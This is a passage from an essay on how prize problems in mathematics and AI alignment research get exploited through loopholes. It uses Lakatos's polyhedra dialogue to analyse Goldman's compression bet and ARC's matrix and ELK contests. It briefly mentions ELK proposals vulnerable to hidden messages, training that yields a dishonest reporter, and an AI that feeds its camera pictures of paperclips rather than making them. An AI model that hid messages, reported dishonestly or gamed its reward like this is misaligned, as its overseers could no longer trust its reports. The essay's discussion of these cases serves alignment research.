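**Exception-barring** means accepting a counterexample and restricting the claim to exclude it. In Lakatos (1963), *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta claims the formula for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids, he adds another exception. The Teacher then asks how he knows the list is complete, and Beta restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The Teacher objects that there may still be exceptions among the convex ones,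 and that Beta may have excluded too much. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex but obeys the formula, with 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces.

Christiano took nearly the same steps with the matrix diagonal. He first patched his rule for missing entries, then retreated to matrices with the whole diagonal known. Like Beta, he gave up more than he needed to, but this did no harm because ARC had little interest in matrices without a known diagonal.

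The Teacher also objects to the proposal to restrict the conjecture about maximal redunds to sparse, hierarchical systems, because something like the thousand unreliable coins might be an exception even among those systems.

**Lemma-incorporation** means finding the step in the proof that fails for the awkward case and making that step a condition of the claim. The Teacher considers a picture frame, whose total is 0. Cauchy's first step fails because you can't stretch the frame flat after cutting out one of its faces, so the Teacher restricts the formula to "simple" polyhedra, for which that step works. Alpha replies with a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid is simple, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The exposed top of the large cube is a ring, and a single diagonal across a ring doesn't divide it in two, so Cauchy's second step fails. The Teacher adds the condition that a diagonal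 must divide any face it crosses.

Even this can exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, but each of the two ring-shaped faces raises it by 1, so the total is still 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. A formula that counted tunnels and ring-shaped faces would cover both this cube and the picture frame.

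Goldman's bet shows why it helps to find the assumption that an entry breaks. The proof that nobody can compress every file assumes that the decompressor has no information beyond the bytes counted, and Craig's entry broke that assumption. Goldman could have banned file names, then multiple files, then downloads, and still have missed something. A rule that counted all information available to the decompressor would have closed the known gaps at once, and Gailly's FAQ has essentially that rule.

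The proposal to let the error of a maximal redund grow with the amount of shared information comes from the same kind of analysis. It replaces the hidden assumption that small errors would not add up with an error bound that allows for them to do so. Even without a proof, the repaired version is a better question than the original.

The counterexamples about redunds are therefore good evidence that paying a prize can produce a clearer problem, although they were honest answers to the question rather than entries that met only its wording. Craig's entry is weaker evidence, because Goldman could have learned the same thing for free from the newsgroup's FAQ. An entrant deserves credit for showing the setter something new, but a setter who didn't read the obvious sources can't count the resulting confusion as research.

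### Could the setter have written the missing sentence?

Such entries show that the problem was too vague in some contests but not in others, because a problem statement can be loose in different ways. The setter can add a missing clause in one line, but a term open to interpretation needs a judge, and more precision doesn't help when the condition asks for the wrong thing. If the setter could have written a sentence excluding the entry before seeing it, and without already knowing the solution, the problem was fit for a prize but carelessly worded. Otherwise, it was too vague for a prize that depends on the wording alone.

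The table applies this test to some of the disputed entries and to the gaps that nobody exploited.

| Entry or gap | Sentence that would exclude it | Could the setter have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| Craig's 219 pieces | All information the decompressor uses counts toward the size | Yes, Gailly already had |
| Matrices with a blank diagonal | The known entries include the diagonal | Yes |
| A hardness proof that uses only full matrices | The proof must cover matrices with few known entries | Yes |
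| Modus Tollens, where "yes" is always right | "Yes" and "no" must be right equally often | Yes |
| ELK proposals open to simple hidden messages | A new reporter in an old test case is not a new counterexample | Yes |
| ELK proposals that rework a broken strategy | A counterexample with the same structure as an old one is not new | Only with a definition of "same structure" |
| A proof with a constant of 1,771 | No error may exceed 3ε | Yes, but it may exclude every correct proof |

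The test works well for the first five rows and gives a sensible answer for the reworked ELK strategies. ARC did not try to run that part of the contest on wording alone, and could not have done so. To define when two counterexamples have the same structure, it would have needed a general account of how training can produce a dishonest reporter, which was a large part of what it wanted to discover.

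The last row shows a problem with the test. Wentworth and Lorell could easily have written "3ε" into their offer, but they couldn't have known whether any proof could meet that bound, and the examples readers found later suggest that perhaps none can. So the sentence also has to allow the entries the setter hopes to receive, and sometimes nobody can check that without solving the problem first.

To pass the test, the setter's sentence has to be one that a stranger could apply. Otherwise a setter could cheat by writing "an entry must serve our purpose", which excludes in advance every entry that meets only the wording, but is no more informative than Alpha's Perfect Definition. A discretion clause on its own has the same weakness, because it defines a winning entry as one that the judges accept.

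Hindsight also makes this hard to judge, because almost any missing sentence looks obvious once somebody has exploited the gap. Craig's case is unusually clear because the missing sentence was already in print. In other cases, a setter could show a few people the draft and its purpose and see whether they find the gap. For large prizes, Rethink Priorities recommends a similar check by a reviewer who is highly sceptical of alignment prize questions. Readers did this for ARC when they questioned the matrix diagonal, but only after ARC had published the offer.

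The test doesn't detect when a prize rewards the wrong thing. Goldman would have had no reason to exclude a fair win on a file that happened to be compressible, even though he would have learned nothing from it about universal compressors.

### Questions that are easy to judge and no longer matter

Setters could avoid most of these disputes by offering prizes only for results that are easy to judge. Rethink Priorities leans towards this approach, noting that successful prizes have often rewarded engineering with a clear endpoint, such as a method for finding longitude at sea, and advising against a very large prize for theory or philosophy. It also reports a suggestion to wait until a well-cited paper has formalised a topic. Waiting would make judging easier, but it would rule out prizes when researchers most need help defining the question.

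An engineering goal can be vague too. One candidate goal for a large prize was to reverse-engineer "100%" of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Even with that figure, the judges would still have to decide what counts as an explanation of each part, as in Casper's much smaller challenge.

A problem can also be precise about the wrong thing. The most exact phrase in the strawberry question, the one about cells, is also the one most likely to send students off to read about biology. A reader who replied to the bounty for contest ideas proposed a puzzle about an AI that should make paperclips but prefers to feed its own camera endless pictures of them. Another reader compared it to building an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, and called the precise definition of a diamond a red herring. Chemists can define a diamond very well, but their definition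 doesn't help anyone make an AI care about the real diamond instead of the picture, which is close to the problem ARC was trying to solve with the SmartVault.

ARC's matrix contest came closest to this kind of failure. Its questions were far easier to judge than anything in the ELK contest, but within eight months ARC no longer needed the answers. The contest still wasn't a mistake, since ARC could hardly have predicted in May how its views would change by December, and it spent only $1,500 on prizes.

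For a small prize, a question that is slightly too loose is probably safer than one that is precise but beside the point. The setter finds out about a loophole as soon as someone uses it, and loses a few thousand dollars at most. A correct answer to the wrong question looks like a success, so nobody has a reason to check whether it was useful. The same people at ARC were still working on the estimators that the matrices were meant to help, so they noticed that their target had changed. A funder who had taken the two questions from ARC's website and offered $10 million for answers might still be waiting for one that ARC no longer needed.
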